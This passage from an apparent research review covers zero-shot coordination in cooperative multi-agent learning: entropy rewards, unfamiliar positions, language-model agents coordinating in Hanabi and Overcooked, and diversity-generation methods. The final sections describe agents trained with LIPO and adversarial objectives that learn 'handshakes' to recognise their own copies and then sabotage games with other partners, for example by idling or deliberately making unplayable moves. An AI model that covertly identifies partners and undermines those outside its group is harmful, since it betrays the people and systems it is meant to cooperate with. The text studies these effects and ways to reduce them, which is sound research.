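In four-player games, agents that had scored almost nothing with strangers now played nearly as well with them as with their own copies. In five-player games, a different network design reduced the gap from two points to 0.14. Training with a copy is therefore not enough to cause the failure.

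The two-player improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. Forkel and colleagues trained four more agents with the same low α and apparently the same other settings, and these averaged 22.78 in cross-play instead of 15.45. Raising α could therefore improve the score by nine points or by less than two. With three or more players, the improvement is far too large for this variation to explain.

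High-entropy agents still use conventions. In two-player self-play, they score about 3.5 points more than the level-1 agents of off-belief learning, which read hints almost literally, and the extra points most likely come from relying on the partner's habits. Separate runs evidently learn much the same habits. Agents trained with different values of α also cooperated almost perfectly, as long as the values were high and close together.

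Networks that remember only their latest observation needed a much higher α before separate runs became compatible. Forkel and colleagues suggest that such networks need very specialised conventions because they have so little room to convey information. This is hard to reconcile with Bard and colleagues' guess that Rainbow agents agreed with one another partly because a short memory allows fewer strategies.

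### How randomness stops an arbitrary choice

A high α weakens the feedback that turns a chance bias into a convention. We can see this in the three-action game from earlier, where matching on action 1 or action 2 earns 2 points, mixing the two loses 2, and action 3 earns 1 point whatever the partner does.

Forkel and colleagues show that when training with an entropy reward converges, each action has a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q is the player's expected score after taking that action. Off-belief learning uses the same formula, with the temperature in place of α, but its Q does not depend on what the partner's past moves actually meant.

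At α = 1.2, the formula gives action 3 a probability of 0.44 and the other two 0.28 each. Now suppose that chance makes one player slightly more likely to choose action 1 than action 2, by a margin d. For the other player, action 1 is then worth 4d more than action 2. If that player responds according to the formula, its own margin in favour of action 1 is about

0.28 × 4d / α ≈ 0.93d

The bias shrinks each time one player adapts to the other, and eventually disappears. At α = 0.5, actions 1 and 2 start with a probability of 0.22 each, and the same calculation gives a margin of about 1.8d. The bias grows until the team settles on one of them. The turning point is near α = 1.1, which agrees with the experiments, in which agents still broke the symmetry at α = 1.0 but not at 1.2.

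Agents that sample their actions from these probabilities earn only 0.69 points on average at α = 1.2. But action 3 is the most probable choice in every run, so agents that always take their most probable action earn 1 point with any partner. Always taking the most probable action is also why high-entropy agents can score well in Hanabi. An agent may often choose bad moves during training, but this does no lasting harm as long as it gives the best move the highest probability.

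### What the theorem guarantees

Forkel and colleagues proved that every finite cooperative game has a threshold for α above which training leads to the same joint policy wherever it starts. This policy is *symmetry-equivariant*, meaning it treats symmetric options alike.

The proof starts with α so large that the game's score hardly matters. Training then has only one resting point, where every player chooses completely at random. As α falls, the score has more effect and the resting point moves gradually towards better play. No second resting point appears until α reaches the threshold.

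The policy at the resting point is symmetric because there is only one resting point. Swapping the names of two interchangeable actions leaves the game unchanged, so the policy with those names swapped must also be a resting point. It must therefore be the same as the original policy, which means the original cannot favour either action.

The theorem applies to an idealised form of training. It assumes that the policy has a separate adjustable number for every action in every possible history, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for many histories. It also assumes infinitely small steps in exactly the right direction, but real training takes larger steps based on a sample of games. An earlier version of the paper also claimed a proof for noisy steps of ordinary size, but Forkel and colleagues found a mistake in that proof and withdrew it. They still believe the stronger result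 is true. The Hanabi scores do not depend on that result, because they are evidence about what happens in practice and were not derived from a theorem.

The form of the entropy reward also matters. The version the theorem covers rewards an agent for being random in its current choice. A common alternative also rewards it for reaching situations where it can be random later. Suppose that matching on action 1 or action 2 in the three-action game opened an extra round with ten pointless actions. Agents could then earn more entropy reward by agreeing on one of the two, so raising α would make them more likely to break the symmetry.

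Even the right kind of entropy reward fails with some training set-ups. Training can rely more on the network's own estimates of future points or more on the points the team later scored. With α at 0.05, heavier reliance on the estimates reduced the two-player cross-play score from 24.48 to 7.94, while the self-play score stayed above 24.4. Forkel and colleagues think that errors in the estimates can favour one of several equivalent moves and so start a convention.

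### Games in which more randomness fails

A policy that treats symmetric options alike may still be bad. In the cat-and-dog game, players without a code for the light do best if Alice gives up some reward to let Bob see the pet. This works only if Bob then names the pet he sees, which he does less reliably when α is high.

Forkel and colleagues tested two penalties for removing the barrier, 3 points and 8 points, and gave either player 1 point for quitting. Under the formula at α = 8, Bob names the correct pet with probability 0.71, names the wrong one with probability 0.06 and otherwise quits, so his move is worth about 6.8 points on average. With the 3-point penalty, Alice can expect 3.8 points from removing the barrier, which is better than quitting. With the 8-point penalty, she can expect to lose 1.2 points, so she quits, even though the team could earn 10 − 8 = 2 points if Bob were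 reliable.

A lower α would make him more reliable, but it would also let the team settle on a code for the light. When the price was 8, no value of α produced the best strategy available to strangers.

In another counterexample, players earn 3 points for matching on action 1 or action 2, 2 points for matching on action 3, and nothing otherwise. Strangers should choose action 3. But under a high α, both players choose actions 1 and 2 more often than action 3, because a chance match on either earns more points. If they then pick between those two at random, they average 1.5 points. The entropy reward keeps players from settling arbitrarily on action 1 or 2, but it does not lead them to action 3, which would avoid that choice.

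The same problem occurs in larger games. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when α was so high that agents no longer learned to play usefully. Benintendi and colleagues repeated the test in three other games. In the game where players must pick the same card out of five, a gap remained even when they raised α to 100,000. In a foraging game, cross-play scores came close to self-play scores but never reached them. In OvercookedV2, the gap closed only after self-play scores had become much worse.

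### Teams that contain no copies

If the failure required playing with a copy, two different networks that trained together should not become dependent on each other. *Exploring Zero-Shot Emergent Communication in Embodied Multi-Agent Populations* (Bullard, Meier and colleagues, 2020) trained such pairs. The sender is given one of five messages to convey and chooses one of ten actions. The receiver is given only the action and predicts the message. The networks cannot be copies in any useful sense, because the receiver's task is the reverse of the sender's.

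The five pairs succeeded 97% of the time with their training partners and 15% of the time with partners from other pairs. A receiver that ignored the sender and always guessed the most common message would have succeeded 44% of the time. When each action had its own energy penalty, success with partners from other pairs rose to 58%. The penalties gave pairs a reason to choose the same code, with low-penalty actions for common messages, but the pairs did not always learn that code.

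A follow-up, *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (Bullard, Kiela and colleagues, 2021), shows more precisely where the incompatibility comes from. In its main task, the sender has 17 actions. One has a lower cost than the other 16, which form four groups of four, with equal costs within each group. Agents from ten pairs averaged 0.95 with their training partners and 0.24 with agents they had not trained with.

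Some of these pairs had learned inefficient codes. When the researchers kept only the best-trained 10%, success with strangers rose to 0.57. Simple arithmetic comes close to this figure. The cheapest code uses the cheapest action for the most common message and the four next-cheapest actions for the other four messages. Any assignment of those four actions is equally good. If each pair picks one at random, strangers always understand the common message and understand the others a quarter of the time:

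0.44 + 0.56 × 1/4 = 0.58

Other-Play raised success with strangers to 0.93, the same as with training partners. It relabels actions that take equal energy, so it presumably leads senders to use a different energy level for each message. This takes more energy, but a stranger can tell the levels apart.

The Hanabi evidence comes from the two populations described earlier, in which Hu and colleagues found clashing colour hints. The four networks in each population started from different random weights, and each learned from its own record of games with the others, so no agent had trained with a copy of itself. The gap was small: agents scored about 23.45 points with partners from their own population and about 20 with partners from the other. The researchers warn against comparing this gap with the collapse of their SAD agents, whose network designs varied more.

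Population training in the cooking game Overcooked is weaker evidence. Carroll, Shah and colleagues found in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) that agents from a population played well together but badly with a network that imitated people. However, their method repeatedly replaced the worst agents in the population with altered copies of the best, so many partners may have been closely related. They also did not pair agents from separate populations. The result shows that practising with a population does not prepare an agent for people, but not whether the failure requires practising with a copy.

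The sender–receiver games show that this failure does not require playing with a copy of oneself, because each receiver came to depend on a policy that was not its own. A cross-play failure therefore cannot by itself show that an agent was using information about itself as such.

### Positions that never occur in training

An agent can fail with a new partner even if it misreads no signals and their conventions don't clash. The partner may do something harmless that leads to a position the agent has never encountered, and the agent may play badly there.

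In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) built a variant of the cat-and-dog game to isolate this problem. Alice sees the pet and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls one odd-numbered and one even-numbered light bulb, and the pet determines which of the two lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and has to name the pet. The rules fix which pet goes with odd numbers. If Bob knows this, he can always name the pet correctly, whichever button Alice presses, so the players don't need to agree on anything.

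Self-play agents still failed with partners they had not trained with. Each Alice had settled on particular buttons, and her Bob had learned only about the bulbs those buttons control. With another Alice, he saw bulbs he had not learned about. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

Overcooked has been a popular test of cooperation with strangers, and Gessler and colleagues suspected that the same problem explained many failures there. In the game, two cooks in a small kitchen put onions into pots, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on plates. Both can see everything, so neither has to tell the other about hidden facts.

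Carroll and colleagues had considered this explanation for their own results and thought it unlikely. Population training should expose agents to more positions than self-play, yet it did not solve the problem. They also tested a planning program, which can calculate a move in any position, and it also did much worse with the imitation of a human player than with itself. But they acknowledged that training on a wide enough range of positions might recover most of the lost performance.

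Some of the observations fit this possibility. In one kitchen, the self-play agent always used the top pot. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents usually expected their partner to walk in one particular direction and kept colliding with people who came the other way, which looks more like a clash of conventions.

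### How much of the failure comes from unfamiliar positions?

To find out, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents in each kitchen with ordinary self-play and ten more with additional starting positions. They let the agents in the second group play with one another and saved every tenth position from these games. Each agent then continued self-play from positions drawn at random from this collection. The researchers repeated this ten times during training, without increasing the total amount of practice. The games between different agents only supplied starting positions, and no agent trained with another.

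| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary | Cross-play, ordinary | Self-play, added positions | Cross-play, added positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cramped Room** | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| **Asymmetric Advantages** | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| **Coordination Ring** | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| **Forced Coordination** | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| **Counter Circuit** | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Two kitchens had almost no gap to begin with. In the other three, the added positions reduced the gap from 118 to 71 points, from 61 to 8 and from 104 to 44. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the failure in Overcooked comes from unfamiliar positions, which is clearly right for Forced Coordination. Across the three kitchens together, the gap shrank by a little over half. The largest remaining gap is in the ring-shaped kitchen, where agents have to pass each other in one direction or the other.

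The experiment may also overstate the role of unfamiliar positions. All ten agents drew their starting positions from the same collection, which reflected how the whole group played. Practising from the same positions could lead them to adopt similar habits, which would improve cross-play even if unfamiliar positions had never been a problem.

Gessler and colleagues then designed kitchens in which conventions should matter. In OvercookedV2, the recipe changes, sometimes only one cook can see it, and wrong deliveries can lose points. Adding positions helped much less here. In a simple kitchen modelled on the cat-and-dog game, the cross-play score rose only from −55 to −17, while the self-play score stayed near 155. In a larger version, the cross-play score did not improve. Recordings showed agents placing an ingredient on the middle counter to signal the recipe. Partners from other runs didn't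 understand the signal and either stopped working or kept delivering the wrong dish.

One of the new kitchens combined both problems. There, a cook who knows the recipe can reveal it by starting to put the right ingredients into the pot. Adding positions raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112, compared with about 170 in self-play. A partner can infer the recipe from the ingredients without a code, but only if it can handle the resulting position.

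These results also suggest a second possible reason why entropy helps. An agent that often acts at random visits more positions during training, so a high α could improve cross-play by making more positions familiar as well as by preventing arbitrary conventions. In ordinary Overcooked, Forkel and colleagues found that cross-play could keep improving up to α = 0.50, whereas earlier studies that they knew of had used at most 0.1. Given what Gessler and colleagues found, better coverage of positions may be a large part of that improvement, but it cannot explain the result in the three-action game, which has only one position.

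### Telling the causes apart

Gessler and colleagues distinguish three causes of a cross-play gap: agents that play suboptimally, agents that play well but cannot handle unfamiliar positions, and incompatible conventions. An experimenter can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. The table shows the expected score in each test if only one cause is present.

| Test | Weak play | Unfamiliar positions | Incompatible conventions |
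|---|---|---|---|
| **Training partners play a normal game** | Low | High | High |
| **Training partners continue from a position that strangers reached** | Low | Low | High |
| **Strangers play with their signals translated** | Low | Low | High |

Games between training partners reveal generally weak play, but small weaknesses can be hard to see. In a version of the 2021 sender–receiver game where all ten actions had different costs, only one code was best. Agents averaged a respectable-looking 0.88 with their training partners and 0.42 with strangers, while the best-trained 10% scored 0.96 with both. Imperfect training had left the others with various inferior codes, which both weakened their play and made their conventions incompatible. Experimenters should therefore check whether the gap shrinks among the best agents, as it did here, or persists, as it did when several codes were equally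 good.

In the second test, two strangers play partway through a game, and then a copy of one replaces the other. If the two copies play well from there, the position was not the problem. The test is straightforward in ordinary Overcooked, where both players can see the whole position. In Hanabi, the agent that stays may already have misread a hint and formed a false belief about its own cards. The experimenter would have to clear its memory and supply only what the rules guarantee about each card, and the network may never have trained on such input.

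Translating signals gives more direct evidence of a convention. In Hanabi, an experimenter could pair one agent with all 120 recoloured versions of another. If one version restores a high score, the two agents had the same convention under different colour names. If none does, they may still have incompatible conventions of another kind, such as one in which any colour hint means "play your fifth card". Bullard and colleagues automated the search for translations in their sender–receiver game. Their program compared separately trained pairs, learned which actions one pair used in place of another's, and passed these substitutions to Other-Play as symmetries. The resulting agents scored 0.93 with strangers, matching agents that were given the correct symmetries from the start.

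In a long game, mismatched conventions can lead agents into unfamiliar positions. If Ben's agent misreads a hint and plays the only green 5 early on, the team loses a card and a life, leaving it in a position that two copies would rarely reach. Later bad moves may come from inexperience with such positions, even though a convention led to the first mistake. Final scores cannot separate the two causes, so the best evidence comes from the first mistake. Off-belief learning's level-5 agents fail far more often when they play a card straight after a colour hint from a level-1 partner than after one from a copy. They make such plays very often with copies, so lack of practice at responding to colour hints is an unlikely explanation.

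## Do language-model agents fail with unfamiliar partners in the same way?

The networks in the earlier experiments started from random weights or from networks that had only played games, so their signals had to acquire meanings during training. Language models learn from huge amounts of human text before they play any games, including the alphabet, ordinary word associations, and the conventions that Hanabi players publish online. Hu and colleagues' argument for Other-Play assumed designers who share no names for levers or colours. Language models do share such names, so they might agree on a code without training together.

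Two papers from November 2026 tested this, and their results appear to conflict. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra et al., 2026) found that leading models often fail to cooperate even in tiny games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi et al., 2026) found that newer models write programs that play well with independently written ones.

### Codes taken from the alphabet

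Hayler and colleagues used language models in two ways. A *text agent* reads a description of the game and its current situation, then picks one move at a time. A *code agent* reads the description once and writes a program for each of the two seats. Five models served as code agents, and each wrote six pairs of programs per game. The researchers told these models that their programs would play with independently written ones, and warned them about incompatible conventions.

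In the cat-and-dog game, where Alice can use the light or remove the barrier for a safe 5 points, the code agents averaged:

| Model | Self-play | Other runs of the same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok 4.1 Fast** | 10.00 | 3.33 | 0.68 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 9.58 | 9.54 | −3.03 |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 10.00 | 10.00 | −1.63 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 9.17 | −7.50 | 1.20 |
| **DeepSeek V3.2** | 10.00 | −3.33 | 0.26 |

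Self-play scores are high because the model writes both programs together and gives them the same code. They don't measure play with other models, where every average is below the safe 5 points. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did far better when paired with separate runs of the same model than with other models, but Claude Opus 4.5 did worse. Each of these same-model scores averages only three pairings. Two matching codes and one clash give 3.33, while one match and two clashes give −3.33, so most of these scores could easily be due to chance.

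Many programs chose their code by matching the order of the words to the order of the signals, with "cat" as the first signal and "dog" as the second. Some put "on" first, so a lit bulb meant a cat, while others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so a dark bulb meant a cat. Even strict alphabetical order could fail between agents that read the game in different languages, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat) in German.

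The same habit helped in Tiny Hanabi. Each player holds card 1 or card 2. The first player chooses A, B or C, and the second sees this choice before making their own. Choosing B earns 8 points if the second player responds sensibly, while using A and C to signal the first player's card earns 10 with the right code. In the original game, the only code that always earns 10 is A for card 2 and C for card 1. Hayler and colleagues also built a symmetric version in which the reverse code works just as well.

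A second, equally good code can make self-play networks fail, but it helped the code agents. Programs from different models averaged 9.53 points in the symmetric version and 6.48 in the original. In the symmetric version, they converged on the alphabetical code, A for 1 and C for 2. In the original, some chose that code and others chose the best one. Methods that cannot use the names settle for the safe option in the symmetric version, which scores 8 points.

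### What happens when the labels are scrambled

Hayler and colleagues also extended the cat-and-dog game to ten rounds, with a blue and a red lever in place of the pets. Alice knows which lever is correct, and Bob finds out after each round. In one version, Alice signals with a square or a circle. In the other, she presses one of two buttons, and Bob sees the shape randomly linked to that button. The link is hidden and stays the same for all ten rounds, but Alice never sees the shape and Bob never sees the button. Revealing the lever every time earns 50 points in both versions.

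| Signals | Self-play | Other runs of the same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Visible to both** | 96.33 | 76.19 | 25.49 |
| **Scrambled** | 73.40 | 54.76 | 51.21 |

With visible signals, Grok 4.1 Fast paired the square with blue because the game description listed both first. Gemini 3 Pro paired the circle with blue because both come first alphabetically. Both models scored 100 in self-play, but if Bob uses one code and his partner uses the other, Bob chooses the wrong lever every time. GPT-5.2 had the lowest self-play score of the five models, 83.33, and the highest score with other models, 62.20.

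Scrambling the signals lowers self-play scores partly because Bob has to learn the link between signals and levers. Gemini's Bob quits the first round for 0.5 points, sees which lever was correct, and can read the signals from then on. This earns 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5 points, which is what Gemini's programs scored.

With other models, the average doubled to 51 points, barely above the 50 available from playing safe. The standard errors are about 14 and 6 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Bob can adapt to either code if he learns during the game, but he may be wrong for ten rounds if he simply assumes the code is alphabetical. The models also disagreed about how to learn. Grok's Alice spends the first two rounds pressing the buttons in alphabetical order, whichever lever is correct. Gemini's Bob would take her first press as a signal about the lever, so he could learn the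 link between buttons and levers backwards.

### Copies that do not understand each other

A text agent and its copy get the same game description but choose their moves separately, and they have not been trained to coordinate with each other in that game. In cat-and-dog, GPT-5.2 averaged 4.50 with a copy of itself and Grok 4.1 Fast averaged −0.75. Grok, playing Alice, turned on the light whichever pet it saw, so its partner couldn't use the light to identify the pet. In symmetric Tiny Hanabi, neither model reached the safe 8 points with its own copy. These failures differ from those of self-play networks, which interpret their copies' moves almost perfectly.

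Gemini 3 Pro consistently used one code, in which a lit bulb meant a cat. In a game with GPT-5.2, it wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, then chose this one as the usual mapping. GPT-5.2 considered the opposite code natural and guessed "dog". In a later test with four models, pairs of the same model averaged 4.5 points and mixed pairs averaged 2.9. Each pairing played five games, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

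Changing a game's wording also changed how text agents played, even when the payoffs stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with a red and a blue light, GPT models removed the barrier more often, while two smaller models removed it less often.

Shared human conventions can cause misunderstandings. In a small version of Hanabi with one life, Gemini 3 Pro named rank 1 to point out a playable red 1. The hint also covered a yellow 1, which was useless because the team had already played one. Human players commonly assume that partners hint only at cards the team still needs. GPT-5.2 followed this convention and played the yellow card, so the team scored zero. The convention was probably in both models' training data, but only GPT-5.2 followed it.

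Text agents did much better in Ma and colleagues' hinting game, where a hint can resemble its target, and reached the human average. Code agents tended instead to sort the cards and match them by position.

A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions raised the code agents' average score with other models in the cat-and-dog game from −0.51 to 4.46. But it made text agents too cautious in the ten-round game with visible signals. They revealed the lever every time and scored 50 with their copies, compared with 83 and 96 without the instruction.

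### Programs that improve through testing

Chirra and colleagues gave newer models up to two hours per run to write a program, test it in self-play and revise it. A model could not see programs from other runs, and each run used differently worded instructions. The stated goal was to score highly with independently written partners, and self-play was meant only to check that the program could play.

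In the easiest version of Yokai, programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.5 points in self-play and 7.3 when paired with programs from other runs. Programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 7.0 in both cases. Self-play networks had scored 7.5 in self-play and 1.6 in cross-play. In the simple OvercookedV2 kitchen modelled on cat-and-dog, self-play networks had scored 154 in self-play and −55 in cross-play, while GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 138 and 137.

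In both games, programs from different models scored higher together than agents from the best earlier method did when paired across seeds. The best mixed pair crossed company lines, combining programs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Some mixed pairs still scored lower than their members did in self-play.

The goal given to the models made a large difference. When Chirra and colleagues told models to maximise self-play instead, the more capable models scored higher in self-play but also had larger gaps between their self-play and cross-play scores. Shared training on human text therefore does not stop models from forming private conventions. Capable models can write programs that rely on such conventions or avoid them, depending on what they are asked to maximise.

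Better models explain part of the contrast with the earlier failures. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in a single attempt, without testing, had higher cross-play scores than the strongest earlier training method in nine of ten game settings. Revision raised the average cross-play score above that of the first tested program in all 30 comparisons. But newer models do not always choose the safe option in the small games. Hayler and colleagues tested three of them as Alice in cat-and-dog. At the highest reasoning setting, Claude Opus 5 removed the barrier in 74% of trials, Grok 4.5 in 49% and GPT-5.6 Sol in only 11%.

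Some of the programs learn about their partner during the game. In one kitchen, only one cook knows the recipe. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program in which the other cook considers 17 possible meanings for where its partner stands and which way it faces, including no meaning at all, and updates the probability of each as deliveries succeed or fail. Cooperation here depends on a model of the particular partner, which readers can find in the code.

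### Following published conventions in Hanabi

In some Hanabi runs, Chirra and colleagues gave the programs a description of the H-group conventions, a system that human players publish. They then paired the programs with Will-Hanabi, a hand-written bot that follows these conventions and averages 21.05 points when it plays with a copy of itself. A team that loses all its lives scores zero.

| Agent | Self-play | Other runs | Will-Hanabi |
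|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-play network** | 24.53 | 15.63 | 3.96 |
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | 24.12 | 23.76 | 5.19 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 21.93 | 18.74 | 7.42 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, given conventions** | 18.59 | 18.26 | 18.54 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 19.69 | 19.43 | 12.09 |
| **GPT-6 Astra, given conventions** | 21.53 | 21.11 | 19.98 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1** | 20.55 | 19.50 | 14.87 |
| **Claude Fable 5.1, given conventions** | 21.81 | 20.80 | 20.25 |

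Self-play scores were again a poor predictor of how well a model played with others. Without the description, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest self-play score of the three language models and the lowest score with the bot. The description lowered its self-play score by 3.3 points and raised its score with the bot by 11.1.

The description helped mainly with a partner that followed the same system. With bots trained on records of human games, Claude Fable 5.1's score fell slightly, from 19.34 to 18.17, and GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 15.53 to 16.92.

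Written conventions also enabled the programs to make finesses, which off-belief agents rarely do. In three-player games, GPT-6 Astra's programs completed 32% of the available finesses with the description of the conventions and none without it. The shared meaning came from a published source, as it did for the human players whose convention gap was larger than that of every off-belief agent.

Chirra and colleagues then trained networks in self-play while rewarding them for choosing the same moves as GPT-6 Astra's programs. These networks averaged 24.28 in self-play, 24.14 with networks from other runs and 21.97 with the bot Will-Hanabi. Will-Hanabi scores lower than 21.97 when it plays with a copy of itself.

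### A network that reads Hanabi as text

Sudhakar, Nekoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, took a different approach to compatibility. Their agent, R3D2, learns by ordinary self-play but receives the game state and its possible moves as text. A small language model encodes both, and the network combines the two encodings to estimate each move's value.

Agents from three separate runs averaged 23.7 points in two-player games, both in self-play and when paired with one another. Comparable self-play networks with the usual numerical input scored about the same in self-play but averaged only 15.8 when paired across runs. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that text makes symmetric situations look alike, since swapping two colours changes only a few words. However, a version that read text but chose from a fixed list of moves had lower cross-play scores, so text input alone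 was not enough.

R3D2 still did badly with agents from other methods. It averaged 10.8 points with level-4 off-belief agents, 6.8 with Other-Play agents and 6.5 with the ordinary self-play networks. These scores only partly support Sudhakar and colleagues' conclusion that R3D2 is more robust than methods designed for unfamiliar partners, because the Other-Play agents averaged 15.4 with the self-play networks. Like the Rainbow agents, R3D2 agents from separate runs seem to have learned the same habits as each other.

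These habits came from R3D2's own games, so their agreement across runs doesn't necessarily reflect human conventions. R3D2's small language model can begin with weights already trained on ordinary text, which may also have given every run a similar start.

### Agreement without knowledge of self or partner

A program that matches signals to levers alphabetically works with any other program that does the same, even one written by someone else. It needs no model of its partner and no information about its own policy beyond the rule it follows. A self-play network learns from its own behaviour how likely Alice is to send a particular signal, but this program gets that probability from a public ordering of words. Success with a stranger can therefore come from shared labels alone. Better results with one's own kind can come from shared habits, so neither result is evidence of self-knowledge.

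Neither paper can fully separate these sources, because the companies' models learn from overlapping text. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that this may help their programs cooperate, and they tested the models' recall of the games. Both Claude models named all six standard OvercookedV2 kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra named none. In a new kitchen that Chirra and colleagues designed, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 81 in self-play and 77 across runs, compared with 80 and 36 for self-play networks. Memorised solutions are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models could still have learned similar general ideas about what a sensible partner does.

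Another problem with comparing runs of one model is that they are closer to copies than to separately trained agents. Two runs of Gemini 3 Pro use the same weights, unlike two self-play networks trained from different seeds. Hayler and colleagues also set the randomness of the models' output to its minimum, so Gemini may have written nearly the same program each time.

Chirra and colleagues varied the wording of their instructions but did not scramble the games' labels. Their results therefore rule out codes that depend on exact phrasing, but not a shared preference for certain objects, positions or orders. A stronger test would scramble those features separately for each player, or use models whose training texts have little in common.

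## Can agents learn to tell a copy of themselves from another partner?

Ordinary self-play doesn't reward an agent for distinguishing copies of itself from other partners, because every training partner is either a copy or a network trained alongside it. To learn the difference, an agent has to train with both kinds of partner, and its best action has to depend on which kind it is playing with.

One family of methods creates these conditions as a side effect. Researchers designed these methods to generate varied training partners, since an agent that has practised with many styles of play should cope better with a new one. Simply rewarding agents for choosing different actions doesn't work well, because two cooks can take different routes to the same pot and still have the same strategy. Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, instead treat two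 teams as having different conventions if members of one do badly when paired with members of the other.

### Rewarding failure with other teams

Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul, in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, turned this idea into a training objective. Their method, LIPO, looks for a joint policy A that does well in self-play and badly with an existing joint policy B. It maximises

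J(A₁, A₂) − λ XP(A, B)

where λ sets how much cross-play counts. If several teams already exist, B is the one with which A scores best.

Because of the minus sign, every point that A earns in cross-play with a member of B lowers A's objective. Suppose λ is 1 and A scores 20 in self-play. The objective is 5 if A also scores 15 with B, and 20 if A scores nothing with B. A can reach 20 by finding a strategy that B cannot follow, or by keeping B's strategy and ruining the game whenever its partner comes from B. Charakorn and colleagues themselves warn that LIPO gives agents an incentive to act against partners that behave differently.

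### Handshakes and sabotage

To sabotage games with other partners but not with copies of itself, an agent has to find out which kind of partner it has. Sarkar and colleagues call an action used to do this a *handshake*. In their Overcooked example, one cook starts by putting a plate down in an odd place. A copy picks it up, and the two then make soup as usual. A cook from another team keeps fetching onions and leaves the plate where it is. If the plate hasn't moved, the first cook sabotages the game, for example by doing nothing for the rest of it.

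The handshake takes only a few moves, so it hardly lowers the self-play score. The two teams may cook exactly the same way afterwards, but their low cross-play score makes them look like teams with different strategies.

Sarkar and colleagues measured sabotage in a small game called Balance Beam. Two players stand on a line with five positions. In each of two turns, both must move one or two positions, and they earn a point if they land on the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty and is never useful. The researchers trained one agent by self-play and a second to score badly when paired with the first. In 16% of games between the two, a player stepped off the line.

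Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour on a larger scale in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*. They trained new agents against four existing ones: Rank Bot, Color Bot, Clone Bot and a level-5 agent from off-belief learning. Each new agent played three quarters of its training games with a copy of itself and the rest with the existing agent, with the rewards inverted in those games. The new agents averaged 23.8 to 23.9 points with their copies and at most 0.01 with the agents they had trained against.

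To see how the new agents lost, Cui and colleagues counted how often they played cards that the game had already shown to be unplayable. With the agents they had trained against, the new agents made between 1.1 and 2.4 such plays per game. Off-belief agents playing with their own copies made about one such play every 18 games. A game ends after three wrong plays of any kind, and the new agents made 2.67 per game on average.

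### Switching to self-play without notice

A handshake pays only if its result reliably shows whether points will count for or against the agent. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added a third kind of training game, *mixed-play*:

1. The program picks a random turn in the game.
2. Until that turn, it decides at random, for every move of either player, whether the new agent or an existing one will choose the move. Training ignores these moves.
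3. From that turn on, copies of the new agent play both seats, and every point counts in their favour.

Nothing tells the agent that the switch has happened. If it sees the plate lying untouched, its partner may by now be a copy, and refusing to cook would lose points. Sarkar and colleagues call the full method CoMeDi. Its effect depends on how heavily training weights mixed-play, as the second Balance Beam agent shows:

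| Weight of mixed-play | Self-play | Cross-play with first agent | Games in which a player left the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% |
| **0.25** | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% |
| **0.5** | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% |
| **1** | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% |

At a weight of 0.5, the agent gets the highest possible score with its copy but still does badly with the first agent. It does so without obvious sabotage, so the incompatibility seems genuine. At a weight of 1, it begins to play like the first agent, and the two get a perfect score together in 24% of games.

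Teams generated with mixed-play also made better training partners. Sarkar and colleagues trained one agent on eight such teams and another on eight teams generated without mixed-play, then had 25 people play with both in the ring-shaped Overcooked kitchen. People scored an average of 3.68 with the first agent and 2.48 with the second.

Mixed-play works only if players lose reward by repeating a handshake, as Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge. If players can signal on every turn without losing reward, they can identify each other again after any switch.

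In *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models*, Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani (2025) tested how much sabotage remains. In their task, two moving points have to meet at one of four landmarks, and the game ends early if either leaves the area. They trained eight agents one after another with each method and paired each agent with its predecessors. On average, 59% of cross-play games ended early with LIPO and 9% with CoMeDi. These averages count the first agent, which had no predecessors, as zero. Without it, they are 67% and 11%. The eighth agent accounts for most of CoMeDi's average, with 57% of its games ending early.

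Mixed-play begins self-play from one randomly chosen position per game. Loo and colleagues instead used simulation to train agents in self-play from every position they reached in cross-play, and early endings fell to about 1%.

### Reinterpreting the partner's past moves

Cui and colleagues used Hanabi's hidden cards to remove the evidence that a handshake provides. Their method, ADVERSITY, builds on the imagined hands of off-belief learning. The agent first chooses a move based on everything it has seen, and the program randomly picks its partner only afterward.

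At the first level of training, the partner is a copy with probability 0.75 and the existing agent with probability 0.25. If the partner is a copy, the program draws a hand by the usual off-belief procedure, lets the copy reply, and adds the points from both moves. If the partner is the existing agent, the program draws a hand that would be plausible if that agent had made all the past moves, lets it reply, and subtracts the points. The probability of being paired with the existing agent falls to zero at later levels.

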